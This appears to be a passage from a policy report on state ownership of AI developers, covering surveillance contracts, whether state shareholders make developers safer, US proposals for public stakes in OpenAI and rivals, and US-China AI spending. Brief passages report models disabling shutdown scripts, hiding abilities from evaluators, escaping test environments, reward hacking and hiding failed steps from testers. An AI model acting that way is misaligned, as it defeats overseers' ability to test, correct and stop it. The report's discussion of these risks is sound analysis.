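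The comparison firms matter just as much. They should match the state-backed ones in age, city, products and earlier sales, and the best would be firms that a state fund seriously considered and then turned down, because those firms also wanted state money. The researcher could then look for patterns like these:

| What the records show | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Police sales start rising before the state invests | The fund picked firms already moving into police work |
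| Police sales rise after the investment, but only in the investor's own city | The city buys from companies it partly owns |
| Police sales rise after the investment in many cities, but not at matched firms without state money | The stake changed the firm |

Even the last pattern would leave open whether the state's influence or just its money made the difference. Comparing a third group, similar firms that raised as much from private funds, would help separate the two. If their police sales rose just as fast, the money caused the increase and the shareholder's identity mattered little.

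There are probably enough firms to test whether state stakes make police contracts more likely, if the effect is large. About 14% of the facial-recognition companies in *AI-tocracy* won a police contract. If a state stake raised that to 21%, a simple comparison would need about 460 firms with a stake and 460 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller increase, from 14% to 17%, would take about 2,300 in each group, which may be more state-backed firms than the industry has.

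Counting only contracts would miss a firm that changed its products before finding a buyer, so the test should also count software. Beraja and colleagues trained a model to classify software by function and intended customer. It identified the function correctly 98% of the time but the customer only 72% of the time, so counting surveillance software would be more reliable than counting software meant for the police.

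It would be much harder to test whether state investment leads firms to do more military work. CSET's data on contract awards cover only two years, with several months missing at the start of 2023, so few firms would have contracts on record both before and after a state investment. If state shareholders mainly help companies get security clearance and secret work, the public records would also miss the most important contracts. Police purchases are a better place to start, because the records go back to 2013 and cover thousands of firms.

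## Whether state investors make AI developers more careful about safety

The argument that public ownership would make AI safer depends on governments wanting AI developers to slow down and test their models. Governments clearly want surveillance software, since they buy it, but it is less clear that they want developers to be this careful.

### Who pays for an accident

Shareholders can lose no more than they put in. If a model helped criminals shut down a country's power grid, the developer might go bankrupt, but most of the damage would fall on people who owned no shares. The government would lose tax revenue, pay for repairs and face an angry public, so in theory a government that owned part of the developer should be more willing than private owners to give up profit for caution.

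An example using Dunmore, the hypothetical developer worth $1 billion, shows a flaw in this. Suppose releasing a model now instead of testing it for six more weeks would earn Dunmore an extra $80 million, but would also add a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would destroy the company and do $100 billion of damage to outsiders, $60 billion of it at home. Multiplying each loss by that chance gives an average cost of $100 million to outsiders, $60 million of it at home, and $1 million to Dunmore's owners.

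| Who decides | Gain from releasing now | Average loss from an accident | Better choice for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners with 100% | $80 million | $1 million | Release |
| Home government with no shares | $0 | $60 million | Test |
| Home government with 10% | $8 million | $60.1 million | Test |
| Home government with 100% | $80 million | $61 million | Release |

The government already prefers testing when it owns no shares, and owning them weakens that preference. If it owned more than about 76% of Dunmore, it would do better to release the model, even though the world as a whole would lose by it. Shares can improve safety only by giving the government the power to act on a worry it already has. In theory, the most careful shareholder would have a tiny stake and a strong veto, while a government with a large passive stake would share in the profits but lack the power to act on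 its worry.

A foreign government has even less reason for caution. Singapore has about 0.07% of the world's people, so if the damage fell evenly across the world, it would bear roughly $70,000 of that $100 million average. A 1% stake in Dunmore would earn Singapore's state fund $800,000 from an early release. On these numbers, a fund like GIC has much the same incentives as a private investor.

Governments can also make private owners bear more of the damage without buying shares. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its models caused even if it had not been careless. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that this might not work and could curtail open-source AI. It would also fail for the worst accidents, because a developer such as Dunmore could not pay $100 billion.

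The officials who hold the state's shares in AI firms are rarely the ones who would have to deal with an accident. China's national AI fund takes guidance from the industry and finance ministries, while the internet regulator, the CAC, oversees most of the country's work on AI risk.

### China's warnings and its funds' instructions

A government also has to believe in a danger before it will spend money to avoid it. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that this happened with climate change, which Chinese policymakers came to see in the late 2000s as a real harm that China should help stop. Chan notes that energy security alone cannot explain their policies, because China has plenty of coal and is working hard to burn less of it. Chan thinks Chinese officials will act on AI safety only once they see it as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand.

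In 2026 Chinese official bodies moved some way towards that view. In September TC260, a national standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the CAC's guidance. The framework describes AI as showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and the committee asks whether the technology's speed and direction might escape human control. The framework also describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. One of its five principles is that AI should always remain under human control.

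In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down.

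Other signs suggest that loss of control still ranks fairly low as a priority. TC260 puts promoting AI innovation first among its aims. An issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* described regulators as concerned mainly with information security and politically sensitive content.

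The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes official statements easy to misread. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to what the state wants from AI, and that parts of its idea of safety would look unsafe in freer societies. ByteDance's state-appointed director can chair a "content safety" committee, but that committee's job is to control what people publish.

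Beijing also wants to keep up with the United States. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that in September China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering". Later that month Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. A government can want both control and speed, but a shareholder who wants both has to choose between them when a safety test would delay a release.

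No known instruction requires the funds that buy shares, including the national AI fund, to act on the warnings that models may escape control. TC260's framework assigns safety duties to developers, service providers and users, and none of its headings deals with investors. The remedies in the *Qiushi* essay concern international governance. The main national rules for government funds date from January 2025 and January 2026, before either warning, and deal with investment losses, local quotas and priority industries.

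Partial state ownership did not keep Zhipu AI from announcing that it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. That is close to the self-improvement TC260 had warned about two months earlier. Zhipu's owners probably did not give it this ambition, since Tencent's chief AI scientist is just as relaxed about recursive self-improvement, calling it "a very plain idea".

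### What a safety term would look like

Lawyers could easily write safety terms into a share deal. A state investor could ask for a veto over releasing any model above a stated level of risk, or for a minimum testing budget. Governments already use similar terms for other purposes.

| Possible safety term | Nearest known term in a state deal | What that term protects |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over releasing a risky model | Veto over the choice of editor-in-chief at ByteDance | Control of content |
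| Duty to test a model before release | In-Q-Tel's payments to firms that test products for a government user | The product's usefulness to the agency |
| Access for outside evaluators | In-Q-Tel's information rights and board observers | The investor's knowledge of the firm |
| Minimum spending on safety | US veto over cuts to investment at US Steel | Factories and jobs |

The reported terms of DeepSeek's two funding rounds cover votes, lock-ups and the freedom to sell. GIC's and MGX's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are private, like most such agreements, so any of them could contain a safety requirement that outsiders have never seen. That seems unlikely, though, because both the developer and the state investor would gain goodwill by announcing that the investor had required independent testing.

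Among the public funds, Britain's Sovereign AI programme comes closest to having a safety mandate, because its priorities include trust, safety and assurance. This affects which companies the programme looks for. It may well help a start-up that sells testing tools, but it places no duty on companies the fund backs for their robots or chips.

Abu Dhabi's G42, which is also partly state-owned, is the best case for the idea that state-linked owners and safety go together. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve companies that had published a policy on how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. But G42 also needed the US government's permission to buy advanced chips, which gave it good reason to look responsible regardless of who owned it.

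### Grades for three Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison between developers with and without state shareholders. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale technological risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded them in six areas on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). Three of the companies are Chinese. Mistral, in which France's public investment bank owns shares, offers a European comparison.

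| Developer | State shareholder when graded | Score | Published safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Government bodies and Tsinghua University | 0.88 (D-) | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | None known, though the state has a golden share in Alibaba's video and browser unit | 0.87 (D-) | No | No |
| DeepSeek | None known | 0.47 (F) | No | No |
| Mistral | Bpifrance | 0.33 (F) | No full framework | No |

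Of the three Chinese companies, Zhipu has the clearest state ownership and the highest score, but it beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 points. The two received identical grades in five of the six areas. All three companies got an F for risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities before release and letting outsiders test the model. If the companies' order were random, Zhipu would have a one in three chance of coming first.

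Zhipu's small lead may not reflect its conduct at all. It was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey, which gave the graders more evidence to reward. The institute also attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, which applies to all three, rather than to their own leadership. It calls deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

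The wider ranking doesn't support the idea that state shareholders improve safety either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all have state investors, but Anthropic and OpenAI ranked first and second while Mistral ranked last. State funds bought into Anthropic when it already had a reputation for safety, which probably attracted them or at least didn't deter them, so its score is unlikely to be a result of their investment. According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have also weakened their pledges to pause development if their models neared danger limits, but so have Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of the companies blamed their competitors.

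DeepSeek's F, down from a D in the previous edition, covers the period before the national AI fund bought shares, because the index stopped collecting evidence just before the company's first funding round. At about the same time, *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely to follow malicious instructions. The next edition of the index will be the first to grade DeepSeek with the state among its owners. If the grade improves, it will be hard to credit the fund, because TC260's new framework reached every Chinese developer in the same months.

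Developers with very different owners have started to do more on safety. In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research arm, Seed, created a team to work on alignment (making models act as people intend) and prepare for serious risks. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* cites a report that no other frontier laboratory in China had such a department. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) adds that Seed planned to recruit ten researchers. By then the state had held its golden share in ByteDance's main Chinese unit for more than five years, a long delay if the share prompted the move.

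CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that each of the main Chinese companies has five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run a safety community in China and want to provide these companies with paid or free help, which gives them some reason to stress how small the teams are. But their students often work at the companies, so they may also have inside information.

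Concordia AI's newsletter also covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, limits on what Moonshot's Kimi will do for cyberattackers, and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it. Moonshot and DeepSeek both took steps like these, although state bodies own a much larger percentage of Moonshot than of DeepSeek. Developers also have a commercial reason to fix reward hacking, whoever their shareholders are, because customers do not want a model that cheats on their work.

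### Paying for research instead of shares

A government that wants safer AI can fund the research directly. Individual developers have little reason to pay for safety tests that anyone, including their rivals, can use once published. A state laboratory can do this work without giving up product sales, and the government does not need a company's consent.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most prominent Chinese example. In July 2025 it worked with Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, along with the results of its own tests, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The newsletter Import AI describes a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models, which reached conclusions much like those of Western laboratories. The Beijing Academy of AI, also state-backed, has done more to bring scientists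 together. In March 2024 it hosted Chinese and Western researchers who agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities, and nobody has published clear figures on who pays for them.

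There is much less evidence that companies adopt the results. Nearly a year after Shanghai AI Laboratory published its framework, none of the three Chinese companies in the index had published one of its own. The companies may use parts of the lab's framework privately. But CMLKevin and Sun say that project leaders want senior researchers to work on making models more capable, and that people at the companies widely see slowing development as too costly. Some people Asia Society spoke to blamed American chip controls for leaving Chinese developers with too little computing power for testing.

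Those are shortages of time and computing power. More papers will not fix them, but shareholders' money could help. DeepSeek may well spend some of what it raised in October on safety, but no known term of the investment requires it to.

State bodies also test the companies' models without owning any of the companies. The state think tank CAICT assessed DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in 2025 and has invited companies to register for a 2026 round, according to the newsletter ChinAI. CAICT mostly did not disclose which model got which result, so customers cannot use the tests to avoid careless developers, and researchers cannot use them to compare companies by ownership.

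China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments coordinated by the country's AI Industry Alliance. In July 2025 companies renewed them under the China AI Safety and Development Association, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Thirteen companies have also signed the AI Industry Alliance's commitments on AI agents, according to AI Safety in China.

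At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers from several countries agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks, but AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had done so. DeepSeek, which then had no known state shareholder, did not join the 2025 renewal of the Chinese commitments. If it signs the next round, the national fund may have urged Liang to do so, but the CAC could have done that without owning any shares.

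## Proposals for the US public to own part of OpenAI and its rivals

The US government owns part of Intel and of several smaller suppliers, but it has no shares in a frontier developer. In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont each suggested changing that. Their plans range from a fund that would pay citizens a share of AI's profits to a law that would give a federal commission half of every large AI company. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, examines which kinds of ownership spread AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. A stake can easily do one without the other, because the gains come from cash-flow rights and oversight from control rights.

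### Four proposals in four months

OpenAI opened the discussion on 6 April with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper of policy ideas. One was a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. According to DevStyler, a technology news site, policymakers and AI companies would fill the fund together, and it would buy long-term assets, some of them tied to AI firms. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described them as a starting point.

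On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution", meaning that people receive assets instead of cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership of US AI firms*. Ava Liu of Harvard Law School uses the term more broadly to mean distributing "power over economic outcomes", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on Technology Governance in the Age of AI* (2026). Nonvoting shares would give people money but very little of that power.

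In a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. He introduced his bill on 18 June.

On 2 July *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), a Financial Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, described early talks over a public stake in OpenAI. *The State Buys In* (2026), from the investor site Universal Asset Owners, valued a 5% stake at about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If a fund paid out 5% of the stake's value every year, each person would get about $6. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI hopes other developers will give up similar stakes, and that the shares might go into "Trump accounts", investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

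When the talks became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. The Commerce Department had similar leverage over Intel when it sought shares while holding money the company was waiting for. But OpenAI made the offer itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, one speaker suggests that Altman may want Trump's goodwill or government contracts. Among OpenAI's rivals, Microsoft and Meta have reportedly shown little interest in the idea, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

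Anthropic has supported sharing the gains from AI but stayed out of the negotiations. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes its proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". Axios reports that Anthropic also argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Sanders's bill cites both companies as supporters of a fund, but that does not mean they support losing half their shares. Universal Asset Owners relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake.

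### What the Sanders bill would take

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover many companies besides frontier developers. It applies to any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Nvidia and many makers of servers and robots would qualify. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, so that the public would own part of only the AI business.

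Each company would then issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of every class. Dunmore, the hypothetical developer with 100 million shares, would issue another 100 million and receive nothing for them. An investor's 10% stake in Dunmore would fall to 5%.

The bill also taxes every later issue of shares, including those that staff receive as pay, although Sanders describes the levy as a one-time tax. For each share Dunmore sold, it would have to give the fund another. Suppose Dunmore is still worth $1 billion after the levy and raises $100 million from new investors, bringing its value to $1.1 billion. The fund's half would rise from $500 million to $550 million without the fund paying anything, while the existing private shareholders' part would fall from $500 million to $450 million. In effect, those shareholders would lose 50 cents to the fund for every dollar raised,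 or $15 billion on a $30 billion round like Anthropic's in February 2026. Developers that rely on selling shares would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to raise less.

The public's return is also less certain than it looks. In its press release, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. That comes from an annual payout of 5%, or $350 billion. But AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise the cash, as the tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*

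If the fund relied on dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because half would go to private shareholders. That is more than the nearly $600 billion of AI investment expected in the United States in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). If the fund instead sold a twentieth of its shares each year to fund its payouts, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in a decade, leaving it with fewer votes to oversee the companies.

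### Who would hold the votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would cast the fund's votes. The president would choose the members, subject to Senate approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. According to Sanders's summary, the commission would include a member with AI safety expertise, but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former product manager at an AI company could qualify after two years away from the industry.

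The commission would also put representatives on company boards. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even where these conflicted with the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. This clause would override directors' usual duty of loyalty to the company. No other published American proposal for public ownership of AI companies contains a comparable clause.

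The bill tells the commission to win as many board seats as its shares allow, but does not guarantee the equal representation that Sanders promised. In many American companies, the candidates with the most votes win. At such a company with one class of shares, a holder of half the votes would therefore take every seat unless all the other shareholders voted together.

The same bill might achieve much less at Anthropic, where the founders' share carries more votes than all the others combined and a separate trust elects most of the board. Half of the ordinary voting shares would give the fund about 25% of the general vote. Lawyers could argue that the founders' share is a separate class and that the fund should therefore get a matching one, but the bill does not settle this. The fund would face a similar problem at OpenAI, where a non-profit foundation appoints the board. The government could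 gain full control of a chipmaker but have little say at the two developers whose models prompted the bill.

Some proposals would give the public control that does not depend on how many shares it owns. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), published by the Senate campaign of Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, supports Sanders's bill and would also reserve by law a majority of board seats at frontier developers for people whom the public elects or the government appoints. Avi-Yonah wants the government to have a golden share.

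| Proposal | Claim on profits | Votes | Board seats | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Through a fund | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Trump's voluntary stakes | Yes, size unknown | No terms published | No terms published | No terms published |
| Sanders's Act | Half | Half of each class | As many as the votes can win | Can block shareholder votes where it holds half |
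| Altman's 5% | 5% | No terms published | No terms published | No terms published |
| El-Sayed's plan | Half, under Sanders's bill | As in Sanders's bill | A majority, by law | Through the board majority |
| Avi-Yonah's golden share | Not essential | Special rights | Depends on the terms | Yes |

Altman's proposed 5% stake would probably be passive unless the deal added special rights, because ordinary shareholders in OpenAI do not choose the board. It would give the public a small share of the gains and almost no oversight of the company.

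### Where the plans stand in December 2026

The US government still owns no part of a frontier developer. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress. Whatever the result of the November elections, the bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to introduce it again. Trump, who prefers voluntary stakes, could veto it until he leaves office in January 2029. The Congressional Research Service notes that if it did become law, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

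The White House had published no details of its own plan by July. On 30 October, Hornstein of The Information wrote in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans would profit from the AI boom long before any of these proposals produced results. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq the following month, so many public employees may already own a small stake in a frontier developer through their pensions, with no say in how it behaves. Now that Anthropic is listed, the federal government could also buy its shares on the market without the company's agreement, if Congress provided the money.

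A voluntary deal would not necessarily share the gains with the public either. According to Fortune (2026), income from the government's current shareholdings goes back to the government with no defined use, and no existing rule would direct money from AI stakes to people who lose work to AI.

### The case for owning in order to oversee

Supporters of public ownership want the votes as much as the money. Their argument depends on four claims:

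1. Private owners will take risks with AI that the public has to bear.
2. Laws and government contracts cannot control those risks well enough.
3. Votes and board seats would let the government control them.
4. The officials who held the votes would use them for the public.

Few of the critics dispute that private owners, who would bear little of the cost of an accident, may take too much risk.

The claim about laws and contracts is harder to defend. Washington has been deciding when OpenAI may release its models, and eWeek reports that it forced Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, without owning a share in either company. A director does have one advantage over a regulator, which is hearing about a plan before the company carries it out. If Dunmore's testers found that a model sometimes hid the steps it had failed, a director could ask about it even if no rule required the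 company to report it. But Congress could also require companies to admit an inspector or a board observer.

Fear of losing customers to rivals has weakened developers' safety promises. A fund with votes in every developer could help, because it would gain less from a rushed release than if it owned shares in only one. Suppose that half of the $80 million Dunmore would earn by skipping six weeks of tests came from rivals' customers. A fund that owned half of Dunmore would gain $40 million. If it also owned half of every rival, it would lose $20 million on those shares, so its total gain would fall to $20 million.

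A government that owns part of several rival AI companies also has less reason to let them compete on price. *An End to AI Competition*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, objects that government representatives with a shared agenda would sit on the boards of rival companies. American antitrust law bars a person from serving as a director of two competitors for much the same reason. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct. If that ban were enforced, the commission would probably violate it by asking every developer to wait six weeks before a release. It could therefore ask only one company at a time, and that company would lose customers to the rest.

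### Owner, regulator and customer

Critics object most to the claim that officials would use their votes for the public, because the government would have several interests at once. It writes the rules for AI companies and buys their products, and it would also gain when their shares rose. Axios calculates that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow.

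The sums would be much larger under Sanders's bill. A safety law that cut the value of AI companies by 10% would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion and reduce each American's annual payment by about $100, which voters would notice. The bill cites Alaska's oil fund, whose annual payment fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Alaskan politicians routinely campaign on the size of that payment.

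One reply is that the government already has a stake in corporate profits. The economist Dean Baker, whose argument Avi-Yonah summarises, describes the 21% corporate tax as a partnership in which the government shares in companies' profits and losses. The tax is not generally thought to stop Washington from regulating those companies. But it takes a share of profits as companies earn them, while a share price also reflects the profits investors expect in future years. A proposed rule could therefore cut the fund's value by billions before it had cost any company anything.

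In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that owners who give shares to the government expect to get more back through favourable policy. They call the plan good but prefer other policies. Universal Asset Owners, writing for investors, suggests that a public stake would make OpenAI harder to attack and harder to tax punitively. If Washington owned 5% of OpenAI and no shares in its competitors, officials would also have a financial reason to buy from OpenAI. That may be partly why Altman wants competitors to join in, though public stakes in all of them would still favour established companies over newcomers.

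A president could also use the votes politically. Board seats that let officials delay a dangerous model would also let them remove a company's own restrictions. With a majority on Anthropic's board, officials could have removed its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons without threats.

The Sanders bill has some protection against this. The commission would publish its votes every quarter. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. But Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have made such limits on removal less secure, and the bill does not stagger the first terms, so one president would appoint all seven members. A voluntary deal might have no such protection. For example, the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president, holds the Intel shares.

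### What Norway's oil shares show

Nathan Sanders and Schneier use Norway to examine whether public ownership changes companies' priorities. Its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, owns substantial stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have steered them towards greener policies. Sanders and Schneier argue that Norway's dependence on those companies has instead held back its own action on climate. They make a similar criticism of American public pension funds, saying that the duty to earn returns overrides any wish to direct companies towards the public interest.

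The fund is weak evidence of how the Sanders bill would work. It may not hold more than 10% of a company's votes, and its main task is to earn a return, so it could not have remade an oil company. A commission with half the votes and a legal duty to promote public safety would have the power and the instruction that the fund lacks.

Equinor, Norway's national oil company, is a closer comparison because the state owns 67% of it directly. In 2025 Equinor cut its planned spending on renewable energy. The government had enough votes to replace the board but did not, which supports the two critics' view that public owners come to share a company's interests. But the government may have wanted the oil money even if it had owned no shares.

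The best reply to Nathan Sanders and Schneier's argument is that the tax on AI use they prefer to ownership would also bring Washington more money the more AI people used. Much of Norway's oil income reaches the state through taxes, which take 78% of the profits. If dependence on oil money made Norwegian politicians reluctant to shrink the industry, the tax must have contributed at least as much as the state's shares.

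Norway separates the roles of owner and regulator more than the Sanders bill would in one respect, because its fund invests only abroad. The Norwegian government therefore does not regulate most of the companies in which the fund holds shares, while the American fund would hold shares only in companies that Washington regulates. Omarova (2026), a law professor who studied Norway's fund alongside public investors in Germany and Singapore, argues that institutional design is central to whether such policies succeed. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* contrasts Norway's fund, which is established in legislation and governed openly, with Washington's "ad hoc, opaque" shareholdings. In these respects, Sanders's bill is closer to Norway's approach than the voluntary stakes are.

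Supporters of public ownership have better examples than Norway. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that public ownership has limited the movement of jobs abroad at Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel. In those cases the public owners wanted to keep the jobs. If owners mostly get what they already want, the effect of a US stake in AI firms would depend on whether Washington wanted caution more than growth. Axios describes Trump's existing AI policy as laissez-faire, so if the government acquired a stake now, it would probably favor growth.

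### Taxes, licences and a veto without the money

Several critics would rather use separate policies to share AI's gains and control its risks. To share the gains, Nathan Sanders and Schneier favour taxing either the energy that data centres use, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, or tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Either tax would raise cash even from companies that made no profit, and the government would not need to sell anything.

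A tax on data centres' electricity would raise far less than Sanders promises. Even if American data centres used 400 billion kilowatt-hours a year, around a tenth of the country's electricity, raising $350 billion would require a tax of about 88 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times what industrial customers pay for power. A tax at a realistic rate could fund retraining or unemployment benefits, but not $1,000 for everyone.

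To influence how companies behave, the two propose a public AI model that private ones would have to match. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built on public supercomputers with appropriately licensed data. They admit that it does not seriously compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, and customers are unlikely to switch from a much stronger model to a weaker but more transparent one.

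Licensing would let a government act on the risk directly, by refusing permission to release a model, without needing a seat on the board. The rule would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI whatever their share structures. The government could also make every developer wait the same six weeks, which the Sanders commission could not easily do. Avi-Yonah suggests going further by regulating AI companies like public utilities, whose prices American governments have set and whose operations they have supervised continuously. The main weakness is that regulators depend on information from the companies, which know far more about their own models.

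A golden share would give the government some of a director's access to the company and a regulator's power to block its decisions. Avi-Yonah thinks the main advantage of public shareholding is the power to regulate, so he criticizes the academic proposal behind Sanders's bill, by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, for offering only limited governance rights. A golden share with no claim on profits would also remove the government's reason to prefer a high valuation.

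Avi-Yonah also warns that voters may blame a government that owns part of an AI company for any harm it fails to stop, which he sees as a reason for politicians to avoid investing. If the government had a veto, the blame would be easier to assign. That might make officials more careful, or it might make them block too much.

The holder of a golden share would still answer to someone. The golden share in ByteDance serves political control of content, and the public learned from a newspaper that Washington had threatened to use its golden share in US Steel. The Sanders bill would require the commission to publish its votes, and the holder of a golden share in an AI developer could likewise be required to publish every veto and every threat of one.

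## What state ownership means for US-China competition in AI

Governments that buy stakes in domestic AI firms are also competing with each other. Four claims recur in arguments about China and the United States: state money speeds up China's progress in AI, state ownership splits the world's capital markets, it makes firms less trusted abroad, and the two systems are becoming more alike.

### Money, chips and a three-month gap

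China spends far less on AI than the United States.

| | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 4% |
| Spending on AI infrastructure, 2026 | $139 billion | About $800 billion | 17% |
| Data-centre capacity, 2026 | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 43% |

The investment figures come from *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). The infrastructure figures come from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which adds up the 2026 plans of 13 Chinese companies. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts capacity one building at a time.

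China's share is larger in capacity than in money partly because data centres cost less to build there. The state also does much of the spending itself. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Wallstreetcn, says Beijing plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, or roughly $60 billion a year. If none of that overlapped with the companies' plans, China would be spending about $200 billion a year, a quarter of the American total. Some surely does overlap, because the 13 companies include the three state telephone companies.

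Share purchases are a small part of this. The national AI fund's entire 60 billion yuan would cover about 6% of what the 13 companies plan to spend in 2026. Rhodium expects state-led investment to stay focused on chips rather than model developers. Chips already received the heaviest state support in 2025, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from the Berlin think tank MERICS.

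Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the difference in spending would suggest. The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, while the best American ones are closed, so the lag between open and closed models is a rough measure of the gap between the countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Goldman expects Amazon and four other American companies to spend more than $750 billion between them this year.

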